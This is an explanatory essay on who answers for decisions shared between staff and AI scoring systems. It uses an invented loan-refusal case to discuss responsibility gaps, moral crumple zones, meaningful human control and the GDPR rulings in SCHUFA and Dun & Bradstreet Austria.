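# Accountability, transparency and organisational learning when humans and AI systems decide together

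## What a shared human–AI decision is, and the three questions it raises

In banks, hospitals, personnel departments and benefit agencies, a member of staff and an AI system now jointly make many decisions about individuals. The system estimates, for example, the chance that a borrower will default or that a scan shows a tumour, and often adds a recommendation. The member of staff then decides. This is a hybrid decision process, in which an AI output and a human judgement both shape one decision. It raises three questions: who must answer for the result (accountability), whether information about the system helps anyone hold someone to account for the decision (transparency), and how the arrangement affects what the organisation knows and can do over months and years (organisational learning).

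### A loan application

In an invented example, a lender's officer opens an application for a loan of 10,000 euros. The screen shows a default-risk score of 12%, which is the AI system's estimate of the chance that the applicant will default, and a recommendation to refuse the loan. The officer may override the recommendation but must sign the decision either way.

By the time the officer reads the screen, other people have determined much of the result. The provider, the company that built the system, chose which past loans to train it on and how to define a default. A credit bureau supplied the applicant's payment history, including any mistakes in it. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions. One of its managers set the cut-off between "approve" and "refuse", and its compliance team wrote the rules on overrides. Those rules might require officers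 to give a written justification when they depart from the recommendation but not when they follow it.

The cut-off is largely a business judgement, although it looks technical. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1,000 euros and a default costs it 9,000. If the probability of default is *p*, lending pays on average when (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is greater than *p* × 9,000, which holds for any *p* below 10%. The applicant at 12% therefore fails. If the manager had put the cost of a default at 7,000 euros, the cut-off would have been 12.5%, and the same applicant would have passed with the same score. The officer who signs the refusal had no part in that estimate.

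### Ways of dividing the decision

An organisation can hand a decision to an AI system entirely, have a person and the system act in sequence, or let both judge and then combine the results. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) proposed this division, and most arrangements still fit it. The lender uses a sequence in which the AI advises and a person decides each case. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside experts.

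Formally, the officer who receives advice can change everything about the case, but how useful that freedom is depends on the officer's ability to tell good advice from bad. Following a wrong recommendation is called overreliance, and it often results from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. This bias can lead an officer to act on the machine's error, for example by refusing an applicant because of a debt that the pay slips and receipts on file show to be settled. It can also lead an officer to miss what the machine fails to flag, for example by approving an applicant with a low risk score whose employer has just announced that it will close.

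People also err in the opposite direction. Berger and colleagues used ten existing datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to rearrest, to examine cases in which a person's own judgement conflicted with the AI's advice. People adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, but kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. Rejecting good advice hurt their decisions more than accepting bad advice did. These figures may not apply to a loan officer who sees the score before forming any view, because that officer has no earlier judgement to stick to.

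In another arrangement, the AI filters the cases first and a person chooses among those that remain. If the lender let the system reject every application above the cut-off, the officer could still refuse some of the remaining applicants but could not approve anyone the system had rejected. In *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?*, a review of 62 publications, Okeke and Abel (2026) give credit scoring as an example and observe that people rarely see the discarded cases afterwards.

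A municipality's plan to use an AI tool in recruitment shows how much the position of the filter matters. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) models three ways of fitting it into the process. In the lightest, the tool only collects applications and removes candidates who lack a mandatory requirement, and the recruiters and the hiring manager score everyone else themselves. In the middle version, the tool's scores replace theirs, and the selection meeting discusses the tool's ranking. Accepting that ranking takes no effort, but departing from it means reading each candidate's full score sheet. In the heaviest version, there is no meeting. A threshold divides the ranking, and no human assessor sees the candidates below it. The software is identical in all three versions, so testing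 the software alone could not show which one was in use. The designs were drawn up before the tool went into use, so the study shows which candidates each assessor could have seen, but not how recruiters would behave.

The order can also be reversed. An officer picks thirty small firms that suit a regional loan fund, and the system ranks them by expected repayment. The officer can add or drop firms, but the system determines which come first when money is short. Okeke and Abel see the danger here as deskilling, which means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a system does the work.

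The human and the AI can also both judge the same case, with a rule that combines their judgements by averaging or by vote. Choudhary et al. (2023), in *Human AI Ensembles*, call this a division of labour without specialisation. If the officer puts the applicant's risk at 6% and the model puts it at 12%, the average is 9%, which is below the 10% cutoff, so the loan is approved. The rule sets an exact limit on the officer's influence. With equal weights, an applicant whom the model puts at 12% gets the loan only if the officer's estimate is below 8%.

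Berger and colleagues tested a version without averages. A person and the AI judge separately, an agreed answer stands, and a second person settles any disagreement. They recombined the recorded judgements in their ten datasets and found this procedure more accurate than giving people AI advice in every one, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than advice, but it did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Doing better than advice does not establish synergy, which requires a human and an AI together to outperform the better of the two alone. In datasets where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the procedure narrowed the gap.

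AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with tools such as a browser or an email account, have made another arrangement common, in which the agent acts and a person approves. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that choosing among these roles is a design decision that developers can make independently of the agent's capabilities.

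"Approval" covers two things. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a required human contribution a gate and an optional veto a switch. Suppose the lender's agent drafts refusal letters. With a gate, a letter goes out only after the officer approves it, whereas with a switch it goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. If the officer is off sick, no letters go out with a gate, and all of them go out with a switch.

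Approving an AI's requests can become a habit, even when the AI cannot proceed without approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate does not prove inattention, since most single actions are probably harmless. But the difference suggests that people object more readily to a plan than to one small step within it.

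A person's place in the sequence also does not show how they formed their view. Baum and Laux distinguish judgements that people form independently of the system from judgements they form through it. Two officers may sign the same form, one after reading the file and the other after reading the system's score. Jadad (2026), in *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships*, warns that teams in high-liability work sometimes use a human sign-off sheet to hide a decision led by AI. The signature alone would not reveal this, and the paper, which is conceptual, does not measure how often it happens.

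### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In everyday usage, "accountable" is a compliment. A lender may call itself accountable because it treats applicants decently. Bovens, a scholar of public administration, calls this accountability as a virtue in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. Bovens also describes accountability as a mechanism, and this second sense allows a simple test of whether accountability exists in a given case.

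Accountability in this sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), insists on the last element because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from just providing information. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints, often cannot punish anyone but may still obtain redress.

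By this test, the lender is accountable if the applicant can take the refusal to an ombudsman who may demand the file, criticise the lender and press for a new decision. A letter telling the applicant that "our automated assessment was unfavourable" is not accountability, because nobody can question it and it has no consequences for the lender.

Bovens wrote about public bodies in the European Union, but two of the difficulties he describes also apply to the lender. The problem of many eyes is that a court, a regulator and a professional association apply different standards to the same conduct. The problem of many hands is that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, its most senior person on everyone's behalf, any member for the whole organisation's conduct, or each person for their own contribution. He considers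 the last option the fairest, but it also requires the most information. For the loan, the forum would have to reconstruct what the provider, the bureau, the manager, the compliance team and the officer each did.

Responsibility, as distinct from accountability, means that a decision and its results can fairly be attributed to a person or body. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Suppose the bureau had recorded a stranger's debt under the applicant's name. The officer may have to account to a superior for signing without checking, the bureau may be responsible for the error, and the lender may be legally liable to the applicant. Some philosophers fear that when learning systems are involved, the result may not be fairly attributable to anybody, a worry known as the responsibility gap.

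An officer can also be formally in charge of a decision but lack the grounds for making it. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, attributes this to the loss of caveats as analysis passes from person to person. For example, the provider might warn in its manual that scores are unreliable for people with less than two years of credit history. The lender's software team displays only the score, and the officer signs. Each did competent work, but the warning never reached the person with the authority to act on it. Hill developed the idea for executives and offers it as theory, without data. It implies that an explainable model does not help if the caveats are lost before they reach the officer, while an opaque model may do less harm if the officer receives its tested error rates intact.

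### Transparency about what, and for whom

Transparency means that people who need information about a system and how it is used can get it. For the loan, this information is of three kinds: information about the system in general (its purpose, training data and error rates), about the lender's use of it (such as the cut-off and the rules on overrides), and about the individual decision, including any explanation of why the system gave that output. An explanation can be clear but false, so it also matters how faithful it is, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the output.

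| Who asks | About the system | About its use | About this decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | For which applicants is the score least reliable? | When may I override it? | What drove this score, and what does it leave out? |
| Applicant | What data about me does it use? | Does a person look at refusals? | Why did I fail, and what can I correct or contest? |
| Auditor | How did the provider test it? | How often do officers override, and with what results? | Do the records allow a reconstruction? |
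| Regulator | Does it meet the legal requirements? | Do refusals fall more heavily on some groups? | Is this complaint a single error or part of a pattern? |

The applicant would find almost no answers in the training code, and the regulator would learn little about patterns from the explanation given to the applicant. Brännström and colleagues therefore treat transparency as a relation between a system and people in a given role. The system is transparent to them to the degree that they can get answers from the process to the questions their role entitles them to ask. When the researchers applied this to the municipality, one of the hiring manager's questions was whether he or she could take responsibility for a decision, given how it was made. Before the AI tool was introduced, the manager could answer this from the process. Once the tool's scores replaced human ones, the manager could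 answer it only in part, and not at all for candidates whom the ranking had excluded.

Their analysis attributes only part of the problem to the AI. In the existing process, there was no formal record of the reasons for decisions made in the selection meeting, and an appeals assessor could not establish from the files whether staff had followed the procedure. When the tool did the scoring, that question became partly answerable, presumably because software stores answers and scores that people in a meeting might only remember. But the tool sends a minority of candidates to human evaluators, and the results do not show the recruiter which scores came from a person.

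Bovens calls openness a very important prerequisite for accountability but says it is not enough, because information can be published without any particular forum examining it. The lender could put its cut-off, error rates and override rules on its website and never have to answer a question about them.

### How an organisation learns

Organisational learning is a lasting change in an organisation's knowledge or routines that comes from experience. An officer may gradually learn that seasonal workers repay well, but the lender has learned it only when someone builds the insight into a checklist, a training course or the model, so that it remains after the officer leaves.

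Such learning needs outcome feedback, which means finding out later whether a decision was right. Lenders get this feedback only on the loans they approve, when they see whether the borrower repays. If the score of 12% is accurate, 88 of every 100 applicants like this one would have repaid, but a lender that refuses them all will never find out whether the true figure is 88 or 95.

In a 1991 article, the organisation theorist James March described this problem in general terms. He distinguished exploitation, which uses what an organisation already knows to work, from exploration, which tries new courses of action to learn about them. Refusing everyone above 10% is exploitation. The lender would explore if it approved a small random share of applicants just above the cut-off and followed their repayments. On the earlier figures, each such loan at a true risk of 12% loses 200 euros on average.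 If the true risk in that group turned out to be 7%, each loan would earn 300 euros on average, and so would similar loans afterwards. March argued, and illustrated with simulations, that organisations tend to neglect exploration because the losses are immediate and certain, while any benefits are distant and doubtful.

A second distinction, from Chris Argyris and Donald Schön's *Organizational Learning* (1978), is between single-loop and double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error within its existing aims and assumptions. For example, when defaults rise, the lender lowers the cut-off from 10% to 8%. In double-loop learning, it re-examines the assumptions themselves. The lender might discover that many defaults began with a first instalment that fell due a week before payday. Its own terms would then be partly causing the defaults, and the remedy would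 be to change the due date. A better risk score would not have revealed this, because the system treats default as a trait of the applicant.

### How the three questions connect

Bovens lists learning among the purposes of accountability because a forum confronts officials with information about their own performance, and possible consequences give them a reason to look for better ways of working. He adds that overly rigorous control can hinder learning and turn agencies into rule-obsessed bureaucracies. A loan officer who expects blame every time overriding an AI system turns out badly has good reason to stop overriding it.

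Suppose the refused applicant complains. The ombudsman asks for an explanation, which reveals that the score counted a debt settled years ago. The lender reverses the refusal, finds the same fault in other files and changes how it imports the bureau's records. People it would have turned away now receive loans, and their repayments become part of the data that shapes officers' impressions and that the provider uses to train the next model.

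The chain can break at any point. An unfaithful explanation would lead the ombudsman to investigate the wrong fault, and without an ombudsman even a faithful explanation might go unread. If officers sign whatever the system recommends, the lender's records will show near-perfect agreement between staff and system, which a manager could easily mistake for evidence that the system is right. A model trained on those records would be learning from its own earlier recommendations.

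## Arguments about who is responsible

Suppose the officer refuses a loan to the applicant scored at 12% and signs the decision, but the score turns out to have been based partly on a debt the applicant settled years ago. The officer did not produce the score, the provider did not refuse the loan, and the manager who set the cut-off never saw the file. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is responsible in such cases, and about how much the officer's signature matters.

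### The responsibility gap

Much of the debate goes back to an argument that Matthias made in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do in the light of them. In short, responsibility needs foresight and control.
2. Nobody has that foresight and control over what a learning machine does.
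3. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

Matthias bases the need for control on how people already assign responsibility for machines. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine upsets this arrangement because its behaviour comes to depend on what it encounters in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and it was not a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thinks that society cannot realistically give up such machines,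 so it must deal with the responsibility gap in its morals and its laws.

In the loan case, responsibility depends largely on what a person has to foresee. If the officer had to know whether this particular applicant would default, no lender would ever have been responsible for a refusal, with or without a computer. It is more reasonable to require a person to foresee what kinds of mistake the process makes and roughly how often. The manager who sets the cut-off at 10% can do that, knowing that most applicants at 12% would repay and deciding to turn them all away. Matthias rejects this sort of statistical knowledge, remarking in a footnote that it is no guarantee against errors by the machine. That is true of a single case, but the manager is choosing a policy for thousands of cases, and the statistics are the relevant facts for that choice.

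The claim that nobody has control is also weaker here than in the lift example. The systems in Matthias's most persuasive examples keep learning while in use. If the provider trains a credit model once, tests it and then freezes it, the model gives the same score to the same data every time, and the provider can measure its errors before any lender buys it. The provider may still be unable to explain why a particular applicant scored 12%.

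Matthias considers having an expert check the output of a program that diagnoses lung cancer and take responsibility for it. He dismisses this because the program was meant for places without a pathologist, and if every machine had a controlling expert, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". The lender is a counterexample, because it wants a person to sign the decision and the score still saves time. Matthias is more convincing when he says that supervision can be impossible for economic reasons, or because the machine has more information than its supervisor. An officer with no time to open the file could reverse the refusal with one click, but does not know the facts that would justify doing so.

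Signing a decision might create responsibility by itself, as a promise creates an obligation. Kiener (2022) defends a limited version of this idea, in which people can close a responsibility gap at will by making themselves answerable for harm that an AI system has caused, which is less than being to blame for it. But an officer who must sign every decision to keep the job has hardly accepted even answerability voluntarily.

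### Replies to the argument

In a 2019 paper on autonomous weapons, Johannes Himmelreich disputed the premise that nobody has control. He argued that a commander who cannot steer such a weapon once it is in action can still have enough control to be responsible, because the commander decides whether and where to use it. By the same reasoning, the lender's manager, who decides whether to use the score and for which loans, may be responsible for a refusal that the manager never saw. The argument deals less well with foresight, since a manager can be in charge of a system whose weaknesses nobody has explained.

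Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, restricts the same premise without denying that gaps can occur. He defines a gap as a case in which an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. He describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks. She can neither predict nor control what it does, but if it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame for her carelessness. A gap can therefore arise only where everyone took due care and nobody meant harm, and Königs complains that believers in gaps have never specified those situations. He adds that such gaps would not encourage recklessness, because careless people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment.

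This removes many of the supposed gaps in responsibility at the lender. If the provider never tested its model on people with short credit histories, it was careless, and the model's opacity is no excuse. If the bureau, the provider and the lender all took reasonable care and still missed the problem with the settled debt, the case looks much like an ordinary accident.

It is hard to know what counts as reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) raise this objection in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* against the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who compare failures of AI with the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Bridges have established standards, but whether anyone can set comparable ones for AI is part of the dispute. The objection applies to Königs too. He also stipulates that his engineer designs, programs and operates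 the vehicle alone, in order to set aside cases with many contributors, which include the lender's.

Some of the disagreement is about words. In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no sense, apparently because the word "gap" already implies that something is wrong. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, holds that some gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option involves a moral loss. Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, argue that the dispute is partly about what "responsibility" should mean.

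Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, challenges the premise that responsibility needs foresight and control. Tigard describes responsibility as a flexible process in which people hold one another responsible in several ways, which do not all have the same conditions. The officer may not deserve blame for the settled debt, but the applicant can still ask for reasons, and the lender can still correct the record and make amends. This seems right, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know whether somebody did wrong.

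Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to the conclusion because "nobody is responsible" can mean at least four things, and Matthias's argument concerns only one of them, culpability. They largely leave both premises unchallenged.

| Kind of responsibility | What a gap consists in | An example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Everyone has a legitimate excuse for the wrong | Nobody could reasonably have known that the debt was settled |
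| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their conduct to one another | The officer cannot tell the applicant why the score is 12% |
| Public accountability | A public body cannot explain its decisions to a public forum | A state-owned loan fund cannot get the scoring rules from its supplier |
| Active responsibility | People do not see, or cannot carry out, their duty to prevent harm | The software team thinks wrongful refusals are someone else's concern |

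Distinguishing the gaps matters in practice because a remedy for one can leave the others open. A compensation fund would pay the applicant, but the officer would still be unable to explain the decision. An explanation of the score might help the officer, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainable AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing the gaps. A specialist may be able to reconstruct an error months later even if nobody could have foreseen it. Conversely, a manager who knows that a system is unpredictable and uses it anyway can be culpable even if nobody can explain its outputs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also deny that learning machines are the only cause of these gaps, since large bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before AI.

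### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens treats it mainly as a difficulty for outsiders, but it can remain even when they know exactly who did what. Suppose the bureau left an old entry in its records, the provider weighted old debts heavily, the software team dropped a warning from the screen and the officer did not open the receipts. Each fault is small, and each party can truthfully say that the refusal would not have happened if someone else had done better. An AI system adds more contributors and a step that none of them fully understands.

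*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the person nearest an event takes the blame for it despite having had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and the crew had to fly the aircraft themselves. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus aircraft, where they monitored the aircraft more than they flew it. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back when a pilot correctly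 lowered the nose. The French investigators listed the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the crew's training among the causes. American news headlines focused on the pilots, and the CNN report Elish examines did not mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the sensor problem and begun replacing the parts.

She finds the same pattern in coverage of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators had to infer the level of cooling water from a different tank, which misled them. She acknowledges that the operators' actions made both accidents worse, but objects that the coverage passed over the people who had designed and managed the systems. Two famous accidents cannot show how common such coverage is.

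Elish also gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault by the time the story became public, nearly two years after the first overdose. The harm from a wrongful loan refusal also comes to light slowly, but the loan file has the officer's name on it from the first day.

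In the problem of many hands, blame is divided among so many people that none of them has to act on it, whereas in a crumple zone one person takes the blame. The first can lead to the second when outsiders cannot tell who contributed what and so blame the person whose name they can see. Fixing one problem can also create the other. A lender that requires an officer's signature so that someone is always responsible may be creating a crumple zone. If it responds by excusing the officer and blaming everyone upstream, it recreates the problem of many hands.

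### Meaningful human control

One response is to work out what a person would need for blame to be fair, and then organise the work so that somebody has it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) take this approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, which starts with weapons, though they intend their account to apply more widely. They argue that being "in the loop" does not amount to control, because a person might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

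Tracking means that the decision process, people and software together, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons concern. The test is what would have happened if things had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It sorted its pictures correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal. In the loan case, the process tracks the state of the debt only if both of these hold:

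- if the applicant had settled the debt, the process would treat it as settled;
- if the applicant had not settled it, the process would treat it as outstanding.

A score that relies on a stale entry fails the condition, because it would count the debt as outstanding whether or not it had been paid. The officer can correct this by reading the receipts, since the condition applies to the whole process and not only the software.

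Now suppose the officer has two minutes per file, which makes 210 files in a seven-hour day. If reading the receipts and pay slips properly takes ten minutes and signing on the strength of the score takes one, the officer can examine 23 files and must sign the other 187 on the score alone. Tracking then fails for most applicants, however conscientious the officer is, because the process can respond to what is in the documents for only about one applicant in nine, and only if the officer knows which files to pick. A rule that officers must justify overrides in writing reduces the number further.

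Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' affair, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together they have all the understanding required, but no single person does, which leaves a gap in responsibility. The same gap arises at the lender if the provider's warning about short credit histories never reaches the officer who signs.

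Giving the officer more time per file would not fix this, but training might. The person to whom the decision traces also doesn't have to be the officer. Philosophers often trace responsibility to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The manager who set the two-minute limit, knowing that nobody can check receipts in that time, is in a similar position. If that manager also knows the error rates and accepts responsibility for them, the decision traces to a suitable person. The decision is still not under meaningful human control, because tracking fails, but the applicant has better reason to blame the manager than the officer.

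The account does not settle whose reasons the process should track. The lender wants few defaults, while the applicant wants someone to look at the receipts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad ends, so a lender with a harsh policy could meet both conditions.

### Holding the organisation responsible

If no employee had the necessary knowledge and control, perhaps the lender did. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation can be responsible in its own right if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgements about the options and controls which one it takes. The lender arguably qualifies, because it can commission tests of the score, change the cut-off and give officers more time, even if no single employee could do all three.

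Their argument relies on the fact that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members. For example, a credit committee might be allowed to lend only if the applicant has sufficient income and a sound credit history.

| | Income sufficient? | History sound? | Would lend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

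If the committee votes on the two questions and applies its rule, it makes the loan, even though two of its three members would refuse it. Nobody could work out the committee's decision from its members' opinions alone, because it also depends on the voting procedure. List and Pettit add an argument from incentives: if only individuals could be responsible, people could organise themselves so that harm occurred and nobody was to blame.

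The obvious objection is that this lets individuals off. Thompson resisted collective blame partly because it blurs the differences between what individual officials did. Companies are also hard to punish, since they have no conscience and, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note, some can easily afford any fine. The manager who set the two-minute limit may have moved to another bank. List and Pettit answer that a group's responsibility is additional to that of its members, who may still be to blame for how they designed or carried out its procedures. That meets the objection in principle, but an investigator who has a settlement with the lender may see little reason to ask about the manager. Moving the question up to the organisation does not guarantee an answer either. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) points out that the idea of a responsibility gap covers harm by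 collective agents as well as by machines.

### Whether a human overseer should be compulsory

Many governments have responded to these worries by requiring a person to oversee the system, sometimes by law. Ben Green criticises such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green argues that the evidence is against this. If he is right, the promise of a human check makes faulty tools look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected. When a tool goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. Elish describes blame falling on an operator after an accident, whereas on Green's account the rule sets the operator up for blame before anything goes wrong.

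The officer with two minutes per file fits this account well. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green making a similar remark about Google's decisions to ban email accounts, whose overseers "are on a tight schedule". Green would put the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would then review both.

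The best defence of the requirement is that an officer's signature alone does not satisfy it. Read in the spirit of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a duty of oversight obliges the lender to give the officer time, training and authority, so the two-minute limit breaches that duty. Officers can also cite the duty when they ask for more time. Someone has to deal with facts that never reach the data, such as a receipt in an envelope. Removing caseworkers moves discretion to programmers and data analysts, whose work, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, the public rarely sees. Berger and colleagues found that people can resist bad advice when they have first formed their own view, so an officer who judges the file before seeing the score may be a real check.

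Green does not think better oversight would fix the policy. An op-ed Green co-wrote, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), warns against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote. Whether the policy helps depends largely on what the lender would have done without it. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants, and officers catch 2 of those errors. If the lender would have used the model anyway, the officers have spared two people a wrongful refusal. If it would otherwise have kept an older procedure that wrongly refused 6, the promise of oversight has led it to wrongly refuse two more people, and an officer has signed all eight refusals.

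## What laws and courts require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people extra rights when a decision "based solely on automated processing" has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A lender therefore has good reason to insist that its officer made the decision to refuse a loan, and the officer's signature on the refusal would seem to put it outside the rule. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, made that argument much harder to sustain.

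### When the score is the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

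Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that producing a score can itself meet all three when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A "decision" can include calculating a probability, and SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

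The Court was trying to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have the information.

Under the ruling, a decision can count as automated even if a human signs it off later. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition with three exceptions, so a decisive credit score is still allowed if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Whoever produces the score must also let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

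It is less clear how heavily the lender must rely on the score. The ruling depends on a finding of fact about how banks used the score, and the Court set no percentage (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The best evidence would probably be how often officers approve applicants whom the system recommends refusing. If they approve one in a hundred such applicants, the score is close to decisive, but if they approve thirty, the lender can argue more convincingly that its officers decide. Officers' overall rate of agreement with the system is less useful because it includes the easy approvals.

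It also matters who runs the system. SCHUFA was a separate company, but a lender might run the provider's software itself. The Court's statement that a decisive score is a decision "in itself" seems to cover that arrangement too. However, the Court's concern about a gap between two companies would not arise, and the Court did not settle the point.

British law puts more weight on what the human involved did. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. These provisions, which took effect in February 2026, also relax the old prohibition. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person affected, hear their side, and offer human intervention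 and a way to contest the result. The tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The two approaches could give different answers. Suppose an officer studies every file carefully and still refuses 99 of the 100 applicants whom the system would refuse. That looks like meaningful involvement under the British test. Under SCHUFA, an applicant could argue that the score was decisive, and the lender would have to show that its officer reached the same decisions independently.

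The European Commission has proposed several amendments to the GDPR. Under one of them, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The amendments are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the law firm Freshfields expects agreement on the package in the first half of 2027.

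### What the applicant can find out

An applicant subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Contrary to its assessment, the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

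CK won a ruling in Austria in 2019 that this was not enough. But the city authority that had to enforce it decided that the agency had done its duty, even though the agency had told her nothing more.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The agency must enable her to understand which of her data it used, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible.

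A formula with two hundred weights would be accurate but would not help the refused borrower. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. The lender could write, for example, "Without the debt on your record, your score would have been 8%. We refuse applications above 10%." An applicant who has settled the debt then knows that a receipt could change the outcome. This explanation helps only if it accurately reflects how the system works, which the applicant cannot check.

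An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value she received on each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU instead held that a company which believes such information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In the United States, by contrast, Wisconsin's highest court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge could consider a risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the weighting secret.

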